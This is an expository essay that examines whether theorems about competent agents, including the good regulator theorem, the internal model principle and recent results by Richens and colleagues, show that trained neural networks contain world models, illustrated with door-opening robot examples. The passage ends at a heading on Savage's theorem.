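# Can theorems about agents show that trained neural networks have internal world models?

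## From a theorem about agents to a claim about a trained network

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that takes in observations and acts on an environment, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a language model that operates a web browser. A world model is something inside or alongside the agent that represents the environment and can be used to make predictions about it. Engineers can build one as a separate component that the agent consults before acting, but many agents built from deep neural networks have no such component. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network in small steps so that its outputs score better. Nobody writes a description of the environment into those numbers, and researchers disagree about whether training produces one anyway.

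Researchers can look for a world model inside a trained network, or they can try to prove that the network must have one. Since 1970, several authors have published theorems to the effect that any agent that performs well enough is, has or contains a model of its environment. If such a theorem applied to a trained network, nobody would need to inspect the network's internals to know that it had a world model.

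People do use the theorems this way. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report on language models trained to simulate software environments, cites *General agents contain world models* by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. *Business World Model* (2026) starts from Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 and moves within a few lines to the idea that "good control requires an internal predictive model that guides the actions". This is also the popular picture of a world model. In 2025, Quanta Magazine described one as something an AI "carries around inside itself like a computational snow globe" and uses to try out decisions before making them.

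The roboticist Rodney Brooks set out the rival view in "Intelligence without representation" (1991), arguing that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again at any moment has little need to keep a copy of what it sees, and intelligent behaviour can grow out of tight loops between sensing and acting. A robot at a stuck door, for example, can push, look, and push again. Brooks was objecting to the objective model then standard in AI, with separate entities that the system identifies and tracks over time. A historical review also titled *Intelligence without Representation* describes this target and quotes his later complaint about critics who thought he was rejecting internal representation of any kind. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks's argument leaves open whether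 successful systems rely on implicit models that no engineer put there. The theorems are an attempt to show that successful systems must rely on such models.

### A robot and a sticky door

One small example can illustrate most of the concepts in the theorems. A robot stands in front of a door that sticks. The door has two states, closed and open, and the robot has two actions, push and pull. A push on the closed door opens it with probability 0.3. In every other case, the outcome of the action is certain.

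| Door now | Action | Chance it is closed next | Chance it is open next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Push | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Closed | Pull | 1 | 0 |
| Open | Push | 0 | 1 |
| Open | Pull | 1 | 0 |

These numbers make up the door's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A controlled Markov process consists of states, actions and fixed transition probabilities. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A door that loosened a little with every push would break that condition, unless we counted its looseness as part of its state. A controlled Markov process doesn't include a reward, so it doesn't specify which outcomes are desirable.

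A policy is the rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives a general form, in which the rule takes the whole history of observations and actions, together with a task, and returns a probability for each possible action. For example, a robot could have the policy of pushing a door whatever happens. A goal-conditioned policy also takes a goal as input, so the same robot pushes when its goal is an open door and pulls when its goal is a closed one.

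The theorems also need a measure of how good an agent is. Suppose the goal is to have the door open after at most three actions. The best possible policy pushes three times and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. A robot that gives up after two pushes succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. It falls short by 0.147, which is about 22% of the best achievable chance. The failure rate, δ, is the largest such share over all the goals in question. Richens and colleagues write the condition as

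P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

and call it a regret bound. The door's stickiness does not count against the robot, because even the best policy fails about a third of the time. Goals also differ in depth, n, the number of sub-goals that an agent must achieve in order. "Open the door, close it, then open it again" has depth three.

So far the robot sees directly whether the door is open. Now give it a poor camera, which reports "open" for 60% of open doors and for 20% of closed ones. The robot's observations no longer settle the true state of the environment, a condition called partial observability. Say the door starts closed, the robot pushes once, and the camera reports "open". Before the report, the chance that the door was open was 0.3. Bayes' rule now gives

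(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 ≈ 0.56.

Had the robot not pushed, the same report would certainly have been an error. A single camera image therefore isn't enough to act on, and the robot has to carry something over from the past. (The calculation is a standard exercise in robotics. Students work through one for a very similar door in the University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*.)

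### The inference, premise by premise

The step from a theorem to a trained network takes more than the theorem. Written out, the argument has up to five premises:

1. Every agent with competence C in an environment of kind E has a model in sense M.
2. The environment, and the agent's interface with it, are of kind E.
3. The trained system has competence C.
4. A model in sense M is the internal model that someone claims the network has.
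5. Where the theorem covers only the simplest agents, training produces such agents.

The conclusion is that the trained network has the internal model in question.

Only premise 1 is mathematical. The others are claims about a particular network, the world it acts in and the meaning of a phrase, and a proof of premise 1 is not evidence for them.

In the result of Richens and colleagues, the environment E is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, follows a deterministic policy, and accepts goals written in a formal notation for sequences of events. The sticky door meets these conditions, but it is much less clear whether the internet does for an agent that browses it. Later work has loosened some of the conditions. *General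 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the requirement that the agent see the full state.

Their C is a failure rate of at most δ on every goal up to depth n, though the proof requires only a smaller set of goals. Benchmarks instead measure the average success rate on a sample of tasks, and for most real tasks nobody knows what the best possible policy would achieve. Premise 3 therefore needs a separate argument, even for a system with excellent benchmark scores.

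This theorem doesn't need premise 5, that training produces the simplest agents, because its proof covers any agent that meets the regret bound, whatever its architecture and training. Premise 5 does matter for the good regulator theorem, which is about regulators with no needless complication. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) doubt that the good regulator theorem is relevant to neural networks, partly because it depends on premises they consider highly unlikely to hold in real settings.

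The premises trade off against one another. Assuming more competence makes premise 1 easier to prove, but fewer real systems will satisfy premise 3. Using a weaker sense of "model" also makes premise 1 easier to prove, but it makes premise 4 harder to defend, because the thing proved to exist is less like the thing people wanted. When a theorem has very mild conditions and a very broad conclusion, readers should check carefully what it means by "model".

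*Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem and goes straight from premise 1 to the conclusion. It also cites the theorem for the claim that an agent able to predict the environment's response before it acts can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. That is plausible, since the agent could always ignore its predictions, but the theorem shows that good performance implies a model, not that having a model helps performance. Nor does the theorem give a reason to train a predictor, because a policy that met its conditions would already have the model it guarantees. Better support for the Qwen Team's programme comes from their own experiments, in which training on next-state prediction improved later performance across seven agent benchmarks.

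### Five senses of "has a world model"

Premise 4 causes the most trouble, because "has a model" covers at least five different things.

An agent can mirror a system, meaning that some map from the system's states to the agent's states or actions preserves some of the system's structure. A thermostat mirrors a room by running the heater when the room is cold and stopping it when the room is warm. Conant and Ashby use the word "model" for a kind of mirroring. Mirroring involves no prediction, and it can be trivial. A map that sends every state of the door to the same action also preserves structure, but only because it keeps no distinctions between states that it could get wrong.

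An attributed model is one that an observer can consistently ascribe to an agent, whatever goes on inside it. An observer who sees the robot push at the closed door, and assumes it wants the door open, can describe it as believing that pushing works better than pulling. That description would fit equally well if the robot were a motor with a stuck switch.

Richens and colleagues establish that a world model is recoverable, meaning that someone can compute it from an agent's policy alone. They define a world model as any approximation of the transition function whose error, for every state, action and next state, stays within some bound ε. They describe the model as encoded in the agent's policy, which can mislead because a policy is a rule that pairs inputs with outputs, not the weights or activations that carry out the rule. Harwood and colleagues, who study a related question, say explicitly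 that they make no claim about the form or implementation of an internal model.

An encoded model is information about the environment's state or dynamics that is present in the agent's internal state and that someone can read from it. Reading needs a restriction, as Li and colleagues explain. Let a network compute its output in two stages, first from the input x to an internal layer, f₁(x), and then from that layer to the output. The world w produces the input through some process of observation, α. The layer contains a model of the world if there is a simple function g with

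g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ(w) is a simple description of the world. For the robot, α is the camera, φ(w) is "open" or "closed", and g might be a single weighted sum of activations. Without the word "simple" the definition would admit nearly anything, since one could pick any g at all and call whatever came out a model.

Li and colleagues add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. First, a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute the same answer directly from the input. Otherwise, the network has only passed along what it received. They warn that this happens more often than one might expect. Plain counts of which words occur near which others, for example, already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding such a map inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned it. The second condition is that no equally simple function can compute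 the answer from the output. A robot trained to announce whether a door is open must represent the door's state, so finding that representation is unsurprising.

A used model is an encoded model that guides behaviour, so changing it changes the agent's actions accordingly. Testing whether a model is used therefore requires an intervention. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 case in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text. Without such an experiment, they could not have known that the neuron affected the output, because a layer can hold a readable model in one half of its neurons while the rest of the network takes its input from the other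 half.

### The state and the dynamics

Each of these senses divides further into a model of the state (whether the door is open) and a model of the dynamics (what would happen if the robot pushed it). A robot can have either without the other. With a good sensor and no experience, it has only a model of the state, while with its camera unplugged and the number 0.3 in memory, it has a model of the dynamics but may have no information about whether the door is currently open. Under partial observability the two are linked, because the estimate of 0.56 depended on both the camera's error rates and the chance that a push succeeds.

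The literature is divided in the same way over what counts as a world model. Richens and colleagues distinguish their definition from work that uses "world model" for a representation of the environment's state alone. Li and colleagues restrict themselves to the state and leave the effects of actions to future work. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also focuses on the state, since it treats learning a world model as the non-trivial recovery of the hidden variables that generate the data. So reading the position of the pieces from inside a game-playing network does not confirm the theorem of Richens and colleagues. Their theorem assumes that the agent already sees the full state, so it gives no reason to expect such a reading to succeed.

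The computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposes a finer scale, which Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and human concepts, presents in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* using the solar system as the example. The lowest level is a lookup table of memorised answers. A map shows where things are but not how they move. An orrery, a clockwork model with planets on rotating arms, gives their relative positions at other times. A simulator that includes gravity can also answer counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier. Mitchell adds, in a remark that bears directly on the used sense, that maps and orreries are tools, useful only to someone able to use them. In Mitchell's view, it is still poorly understood what plays the part of the user when the model is inside a brain or a network.

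### Three robots that all push

The difference between the senses is clearest in systems that behave alike. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considered two systems that match in everything they do and would do under other conditions, but differ in the information processing behind their behaviour. Three door-opening robots are a simpler example. Each robot sees the door, and its only goal is to get the door open and keep it open. The best policy for this goal is to push whether the door is closed or open.

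The reflex robot has a motor that pushes whenever the power is on, and its sensor is not connected to anything. The table robot stores two rows, "closed: push" and "open: push", and looks up the row for the state its sensor detects. The planner stores the door's four rows of transition probabilities. Before each move, it calculates the chance that the door will be open after a push and the chance that it will be open after a pull, then takes the action with the higher chance.

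| Sense | Reflex | Lookup table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the door | Only in the empty sense | Its states, one row for each | Its states and dynamics |
| Attributed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recoverable | Two comparisons, no probabilities | The same | The same |
| Encoded | Nothing | The state, copied from the input | The state, also copied, and the dynamics |
| Used | Nothing | Nothing, for this goal | The dynamics |

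The table robot's entry in the last row may look odd, because its internal state does register whether the door is open. But tampering with that state so that the robot looked up the "open" row at a closed door would not change its action, because both rows contain the same one. The planner does respond to tampering, and in the right way. If someone swaps its stored figures for pushing and pulling at a closed door, it starts to pull. If someone instead raises the stored 0.3 to 0.8, it keeps pushing, as a robot with that belief should.

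Because all three share one policy, an observer can recover only the same, very limited information from each. Harwood and colleagues calculate how much. They take an environment with n states and m actions, begin with all possible transition functions equally likely, and ask how much one learns from being told which deterministic policy is optimal for a given reward. For any reward that differs between at least two states, the answer is n log m bits. There are mⁿ such policies. For any two of them, swapping the transition probabilities of their chosen actions wherever those actions differ turns an environment in which one policy is optimal into one in which the other is. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ.

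For the door, n and m are both 2, so the answer is two bits. One is that a push is more likely than a pull to leave a closed door open, and the other is the same comparison for an open door. The two bits don't include the number 0.3, because as long as pulling never opens the door, any chance of success above zero makes "always push" the best policy.

To recover the figure of 0.3 from a robot's behaviour, one has to give it goals for which the best choice depends on that figure. Suppose there is also a side corridor, with a sign giving the probability q that it is clear, and the robot gets one attempt at reaching the next room, either by a single push or by the corridor. The best choice is to push when q is below 0.3 and to take the corridor when q is above it. The planner compares q with its stored figure. The reflex robot always pushes, so when the sign reads 0.9 it achieves only a third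 of the best possible chance, a failure rate of 67%, and no longer counts as a competent agent. A larger lookup table, with a row for each of the signs 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on, can match the planner on all of those signs. An observer who knows that the robot chooses well, and sees it switch from pushing to the corridor between 0.25 and 0.35, can conclude that a push works with a probability in that range.

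Each row of that table contains the word "push" or the word "corridor", not the number, and only one row is active at the moment of decision. The probability can be recovered from the policy even though the robot's internal state doesn't encode it. In a sense the number is in the robot too, spread across the rows, because the whole table is inside it. If the reading function can be arbitrarily complex, anything someone can compute from a policy they can also compute from the machinery that produces it, by running the machinery on every input. Li and colleagues insist on simple functions for this reason. They would also deny that a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up sequences of moves has a model of the game, even if it never makes a mistake.

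Few of the senses entail one another. A used model is an encoded model by definition. An encoded model of the state also involves some mirroring, because the internal layer then varies with the door. A recoverable model is also, at least roughly, an attributed one, because an observer who has computed a transition function from a competent agent's choices can ascribe that function to the agent without contradiction, within the limits set by ε and δ. An attributed model need not be recoverable, since one can ascribe a push probability of 0.3 or of 0.9 to any of the three original robots.

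The popular claim doesn't follow, because a world model can be mirrored, attributed or recoverable without being used. The reverse inference is unreliable too, since the planner with a single goal uses the figure 0.3 every time it acts, but its behaviour never reveals that figure. Concluding from a theorem about policies that a network consults an internal model requires further evidence, either about what training tends to produce or from looking inside the network. *Business World Model* makes this inference when it goes from a regulator that is a model of its system to an internal predictive model that guides actions.

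### Definitions in current use

The question is harder to answer because there is no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports. The paper proposes that a world model compresses the state transitions of the physical world under a limited budget of computation. It also distinguishes two traditions and leans toward the first, which treats a world model chiefly as a means of understanding the present situation and uses prediction as a training signal. The second treats a world model chiefly as a means of simulating future states.

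Most of the definitions from 2026 describe things that engineers build on purpose, so they don't address the question that the theorems do. *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) divides world modelling into inferring a persistent state from observations, simulating how that state changes, and producing different futures for different actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) also centres on the effects of actions, but says explicitly that a world model need not serve any planner, so a weather emulator can qualify. Use by an agent is optional under that definition, whereas it was the snow globe's whole purpose. The survey *World Models* (2026) includes the agent again, describing models that enable it to form compact representations of its environment and predict how the environment may change.

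Zhu gives the broadest definition, on which a world model is a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and supports understanding, prediction or decision-making. Zhu notes that one can view even an action policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. A definition this broad makes premise 4 easy to grant for almost any theorem, but it also makes the conclusion less informative about what happens inside the network.

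The extreme case is World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), which sorts world models by their output. Renderers produce images for people to look at, simulators produce states of the world, and planners produce actions. The Shanghai team object that this classifies the outputs without specifying what the model behind them is. A planner in this taxonomy takes an observation and a goal and returns the next action, which is the definition of a goal-conditioned policy. Every agent that Richens and colleagues consider, including the incompetent ones, would then count as a world model by definition, with no need for a theorem.

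## The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle

The good regulator theorem is the oldest of these results, and its definition of a model is almost as broad as World Labs' definition of a planner. Engineers who had to control something complicated, such as the traffic around an airport, often began by building a model of it, but nobody had shown that they needed one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a model was necessary, and hoped the same proof would give the study of the brain a theoretical basis.

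### System, regulator and outcome

In the theorem, a system is in one of several states, s, each with a fixed probability. A regulator responds with an action, r, and its policy is a set of probabilities P(r | s). The state and the action together determine an outcome, z = ψ(r, s). Conant and Ashby judge the regulator by the entropy of the outcome,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

which measures how widely the outcomes vary. It is zero if the same outcome always occurs. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

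This criterion does not require the outcome to be desirable. A thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F would count as an excellent regulator. Harwood (2024) uses this example in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, borrowing it from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem. Conant and Ashby also discuss a more natural criterion, which requires every outcome to fall within a set of good ones, but their proof uses entropy instead.

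For example, suppose a robot has to steady a light door in a draughty corridor. The air is still, blows the door open, or blows the door shut, each with probability 1/3, and the robot can sense which. It can wait, push, pull, or drop a hook that holds the door ajar.

| Air | Wait | Push | Pull | Hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still | Ajar | Open | Shut | Ajar |
| Blowing the door open | Open | Open | Ajar | Ajar |
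| Blowing the door shut | Shut | Ajar | Shut | Ajar |

### The proof

The main step is the lemma that, in any given state of the system, all the actions an optimal regulator might take lead to the same outcome.

Ignoring the hook for now, suppose the robot waits in still air, pulls when the wind blows the door open, and tosses a coin between pushing and waiting when the wind blows the door shut. The door then ends up ajar with probability 5/6 and shut with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The robot can lower the entropy by pushing more often when the wind blows the door shut, because this moves probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one. If it always pushes in that wind, the door is always ajar and the entropy is zero.

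The same argument works in general. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes produces outcome z₁ and sometimes z₂, and that z₁ is at least as common as z₂ overall. Moving a little probability from z₂ to z₁ in that state changes the entropy at a rate of log₂(p(z₂)/p(z₁)) per unit of probability moved. This rate is negative if z₁ is more common. If the two are equally common, it becomes negative as soon as any probability has moved. The entropy therefore falls, so the original regulator was not optimal.

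This argument requires changing the regulator's behaviour in one state without changing it in any other. That is possible only if the regulator can tell the states apart, so the proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system.

The lemma still lets the regulator choose at random between actions with the same outcome. Once the hook is available, a robot in still air can toss a coin to decide whether to wait or drop the hook, and the door ends up ajar either way. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. For each state of the system, they pick one of the equivalent actions and give it probability 1, which produces a function h from states to actions.

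The good regulator theorem proves only that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this regulator a model because its actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

### A hook counts as a model

With the hook available, the robot has two ways to keep the door ajar in each of the three kinds of air, so it has eight deterministic optimal policies. One is to wait in still air, pull against one wind and push against the other. An observer could then work out the state of the air from the robot's action, learning log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Another is to drop the hook every time. The action then reveals nothing about the air, but it is still a constant function of the air's state. Both policies count as models of the wind under the theorem.

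The simplicity requirement doesn't help, because it excludes only randomness. A stronger preference for simplicity, such as for using as few different actions as possible, would select the hook, the policy that carries the least information. Someone designing a regulator for this door would waste effort by starting with a model of the wind, although Conant and Ashby thought their theorem would reassure the designer of a regulator that "A model will be needed; let's build one".

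### The title and the theorem

The paper proves less than its title states. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on it in 2016, complaining that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly states the theorem's hypotheses and conclusion. He ended up stating his own guess at the core of the result. One problem is the word "every" in the title, since a robot that tosses a coin between waiting and hooking is an optimal regulator, but its action isn't a function of the air's state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that Conant and Ashby establish only that some good regulators are models, before proving their own theorem about the beliefs an observer can attribute to a regulator.

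Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that this "may be the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. People who make a model usually reconstruct something they can't see from information about it. Conant and Ashby's regulator receives the system's state directly, so even a regulator that hands the state back unchanged counts as a model. (The condition that Li and colleagues place on learned models, that one can't read the answer just as simply from the input, excludes this case.)

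Wentworth partly fixes this by giving the regulator other data from which it could work out the state. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves exactly like one that first works out the state and then acts on it. But a lookup table from data to actions could behave the same way, and Harwood makes the same point about the original theorem in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025). Wentworth proves a different theorem about what a regulator stores, using extra assumptions about memory.

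In Conant and Ashby's defence, their theorem is correct but modest when read with their own definitions, and they claimed no more than that. Their abstract restricts the result to regulators that are both maximally successful and maximally simple. They say that some optimal regulators may not be models, and they admit that "model" has so many definitions that one could make almost any assertion true by choosing among them.

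But the defence fails for the paper's conclusions. According to the abstract, it follows that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, and the paper ends with the claim that there can no longer be any question that the brain "must" model its environment. The proof does not involve learning, and a brain that always produced the same response could satisfy the theorem in a suitable environment.

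Most later readers have accepted the title's claim as stated. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticises people who use the theorem to argue that machines are conscious, but accepts without reservation that regulation requires internal models.

### Cancelling a disturbance

Conant and Ashby called feedback primitive and inferior because a regulator that relies on it can respond only after an error has occurred. They point out that a cow's brain can raise heat production when the animal's skin senses cold air, before its blood has cooled at all. Control engineers took feedback more seriously, and their theorem about it is more informative.

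Suppose the robot has no hook and has to hold the door at an exact position by force. Let y be the door's distance from that position, u the robot's force and d the wind's force, and let the door move according to

dy/dt = −ay + u + d,

where a is a positive number that describes the pull of the door's own spring. In the simplest kind of feedback, the robot pushes back in proportion to the error, so u = −ky. Against a constant wind, the door comes to rest at y = d/(a + k). If a = 1 and d = 10, then k = 4 leaves an error of 2, and k = 99 leaves an error of 0.1. No finite k removes the error, because this robot stops pushing when the error is zero.

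Integral control solves the problem by adding a running total of past errors, z:

dz/dt = y and u = −ky − cz, with c > 0.

The total stops changing only when y = 0, so the door can come to rest only at the target. There cz = d, so the robot pushes against the wind with equal force. The robot does this without being given the wind's strength or the spring's stiffness.

The integrator works because, when the error is zero, its contents z follow the equation dz/dt = 0, and a constant wind d follows the same equation, dd/dt = 0. This shared equation is the "internal model" in the simplest case.

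If the wind instead rises and falls as a sine wave, d = A sin(ωt + φ), the integrator fails. Zero error would freeze z, and a frozen z produces a constant force, which can't cancel a changing one. The wind now follows the equation d″ = −ω²d, where the two marks stand for differentiating twice with respect to time. The robot therefore needs a component that can follow this equation too:

z″ = −ω²z + y and u = −ky − cz′.

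When y = 0, this component oscillates by itself at frequency ω. Early errors adjust the size and timing of the oscillation until the robot's force cancels the wind's. The designer must build in ω but needn't know A or φ in advance.

These examples show that an internal model is enough for perfect regulation. According to the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved in 1976 for linear systems with fixed parameters and finitely many variables, a robust controller must have one. A robot programmed to push with a constant force of 10 against a wind of 10 also achieves zero error, but not if its motor weakens slightly. Francis and Wonham showed that any controller that keeps the error at zero in the long run, despite small changes of this kind, must use feedback from the quantity it regulates and must contain a copy of the dynamics of the disturbances and of any moving target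 it has to follow.

This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's. It concerns the controller's machinery, and the copy it guarantees is a used model in the sense introduced earlier, because changing the oscillator's state changes the robot's force, and stopping the oscillator makes the door begin to swing.

The copy covers very little of the world, though. It includes the wind's equation of motion but not the door's, and the robot works without knowing a. It also can't replace a transition function, because in this theory the robot's actions don't affect the wind.

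The principle also applies only to perfect regulation. The robot with k = 99 and no integrator gets within 0.1 of its target without any internal model of the wind, which might well be enough for an engineer. Perfect regulation requires an exact internal model, so an oscillator tuned to slightly the wrong frequency leaves a residual error. *Regulation Without Calibration*, an article in IEEE Control Systems Magazine, describes the required calibration as unrealistic.

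### The general version and its assumptions

Control theorists later removed the linear equations. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states a version that uses only sets and functions, so that it could apply to almost any machine. It has an environment that produces disturbances or targets, a "plant", which is the thing under control (here, the door), and a controller. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind results of this kind and say which ones they find hard to accept:

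1. The environment runs by itself, and neither the plant nor the controller affects it.
2. Regulation succeeds: wherever the whole system starts, it eventually enters a set of target states and stays there.
3. Once the system is in its long-run target states, the controller's next state depends only on its present state, as if its sensor were unplugged.
4. In the long run, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

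Assumption 3 fits the oscillator, which receives no signal when the error is zero. Baltieri and colleagues point out that many ordinary controllers violate it. When there is noise and the target is a range instead of a point, a controller has to keep reacting to stay within it. Baltieri and colleagues also consider assumption 4 strong and hard to justify in practice.

They derive from the first three assumptions that the controller models the whole system, including itself. Adding assumption 4 gives the more familiar conclusion that it models the environment. They define a model as a map from the states of one system onto the states of another that respects the dynamics. Letting the environment take a step and then looking up the matching controller state gives the same result as looking up the matching state first and then letting the controller take a step. They stress that this map exists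 only in an outside observer's description of the two systems and is not a mechanism inside the controller.

The hook also passes this test. Suppose the wind follows a fixed cycle and the robot drops the hook and leaves it down. The wind changes on its own, the door stays ajar, the hook's state never changes, and each state of the wind occurs with only one state of the door and hook. All four assumptions hold, and the resulting model of the wind has a single state.

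Wonham excludes this case with a condition called detectability, which requires that someone who watches the controller's states for long enough, while regulation is perfect, can work out which state the environment started in. A hook that never moves doesn't provide this information. Under this condition, Wonham proves that different states of the environment correspond to different states of the controller, so the copy leaves nothing out.

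If two different states of the environment corresponded to the same controller state, then under assumption 3 the controller would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases from then on. Observing the controller could never distinguish the two cases, which contradicts detectability. So the theorem rules out a controller that loses information, but mostly because it assumes that the controller's history contains that information.

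One can also drop detectability by merging environment states that the controller's history doesn't distinguish. Wonham mentions this option, and Harwood argues in *The Internal Model Principle* (2025) that it is the best way to understand the condition. For the hooked door, however, this merges every kind of wind into a single state, so the hook is a faithful model only of an environment that never changes.

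### Thobani's triviality objection

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, turns cases like these into a general argument against both results. Its steps are as follows:

1. Researchers cite the two results as proof that a capable agent needs an internal model, meaning something the agent can use to predict or simulate its environment.
2. The results themselves use weaker definitions. For Conant and Ashby, a regulator is a model if its state is a function of the system's state. For Wonham, a controller has a model if it runs autonomously during perfect regulation and has a different state for each state of the environment.
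3. Some systems meet these definitions without having an internal model in the sense of step 1.
4. The results are therefore no evidence that capable agents need internal models in that sense.

Step 1 is documented. Thobani quotes psychologists who concluded that, to regulate its dealings with the world, the brain must "build and use a model of that environment", and found robotics papers that rely on the results. Step 2 follows from the definitions. The argument therefore depends on the examples for step 3.

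Thobani argues against Conant and Ashby with the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest optimal putter stays at one angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. This putter, like the hook, meets every condition of the theorem without representing anything.

Thobani argues against Wonham using the example of a bicycle with a suspension spring. The environment is the height of the ground under the front wheel and how much that height is about to change. The controller is the spring, which has a different length for each height. Each change in height is half the one before, until the changes become so small that the ground stays level. Regulation counts as perfect when the bicycle is level. Thobani argues that all of Wonham's conditions hold, but that the spring isn't a model of the terrain. It doesn't use its length to predict anything,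 and it matches the ground only because the ground is pressing on it. If someone took the spring off the bicycle, they couldn't use it to learn anything about the terrain ahead.

This example shows that the definition is loose, but it's an odd case of regulation. The bicycle ends up level because the ground does, and a rigid frame would also satisfy the criterion. One could also reply that the theorem should require the controller to keep matching the environment without causal contact, which would exclude the spring.

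Thobani's last example meets that requirement too. A rock lies on a beach where high and low waves alternate. Either a high first wave throws it far up the beach or a low first wave drags it down to the seabed, and it stays there. The rock also contains a clock, such as a steady pattern of radioactive emission. Its location shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its clock shows how many waves have passed, so together they determine whether the current wave is high or low. If an observer sorts the rock's states into two groups, one for high waves and one for low, the rock alternates between the groups exactly as the waves alternate, although no wave affects it after the first.

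The rock doesn't use this correspondence for anything. Thobani adds that nobody else could use it either, because each group contains infinitely many clock readings and no one could store the list. This objection is weak for this rock, since a simple rule can replace the list. If the rock is on the beach and the number of waves since the first is even, the wave is high. The objection is much stronger for a complicated environment, where sorting the clock readings would mean calculating the environment's whole history. The knowledge of the dynamics would then be in the sorting rule and not in the rock.

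The objection doesn't apply equally to the two results. It is decisive against the popular use of Conant and Ashby's theorem, because the fixed putter and the hook are optimal regulators in their sense and so count as models under the theorem. It also succeeds against the claim that Wonham's general version proves that an internal model, in the ordinary sense, is necessary. Thobani chose that version because it covers the most systems, but it is so general that it also covers springs and rocks.

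Francis and Wonham's linear version is harder to dismiss. In it, the forces of the wind and the robot add together, so the robot can hold the door exactly on target only by producing a force equal and opposite to the wind's. The hook blocks the wind without matching its force, which no linear controller can do. The oscillator also comes close to meeting Thobani's own standard for a genuine model, that an agent must be able to use the model's variables as predictions that guide its behaviour. It keeps oscillating in step with the wind while the error signal is zero, and the robot's success depends on it. But the robot can't use it to compare actions, so it falls well short of the simulator that people usually have in mind when they cite the principle.

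### An algorithmic version

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, offers a regulator theorem that doesn't need linear equations, known probabilities or perfect regulation. It treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs, W and R, that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. K(x) stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A regulator is good if the world's output is simpler with the regulator switched on than with it switched off:

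Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on) > 0.

The regulator contains a model of the world if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

Ruffini assumes that each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior probability. The main theorem is that, given the observed output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most C × 2^(M − Δ), where C is a constant. This is because a world that produces complicated output without a regulator must itself have a long description. Unless the regulator shares some of that description, the pair takes many bits to specify.

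This version covers regulators that the internal model principle leaves out. An ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator and lets the temperature drift within a band, so it never regulates perfectly. Ruffini still counts it as containing a highly compressed model, because its rule reflects the fact that heating raises the temperature. "Model" here means shared information, in any form and anywhere in the regulator. K cannot be computed exactly, so in practice one has to estimate Δ with compression software.

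Ruffini concludes that when Δ is large, the regulator is exponentially unlikely to share little information with its world. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits the probability of each pair of regulator and world separately. The hook turns a complicated pattern of wind into a constant output, so Δ is large, but M can't be much more than the few bits needed to describe a hook. The pair of the hook and one specific pattern of wind is very improbable. But replacing the hook with an elaborate regulator that shares a lot of information with the same wind makes the pair no more probable, because the joint description must still include the wind and so is about as long or longer. There are also so many complicated patterns of wind that the pairs containing a hook can add up to a substantial probability.

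## Theorems that attribute beliefs to an agent from its behaviour

The regulator theorems are about a correspondence between an agent and its world. Decision theorists instead ask what an agent would have to believe and want for its choices to make sense. If the choices are consistent enough, a representation theorem gives beliefs and desires that fit them, and the result is an attributed model.

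### Savage's theorem

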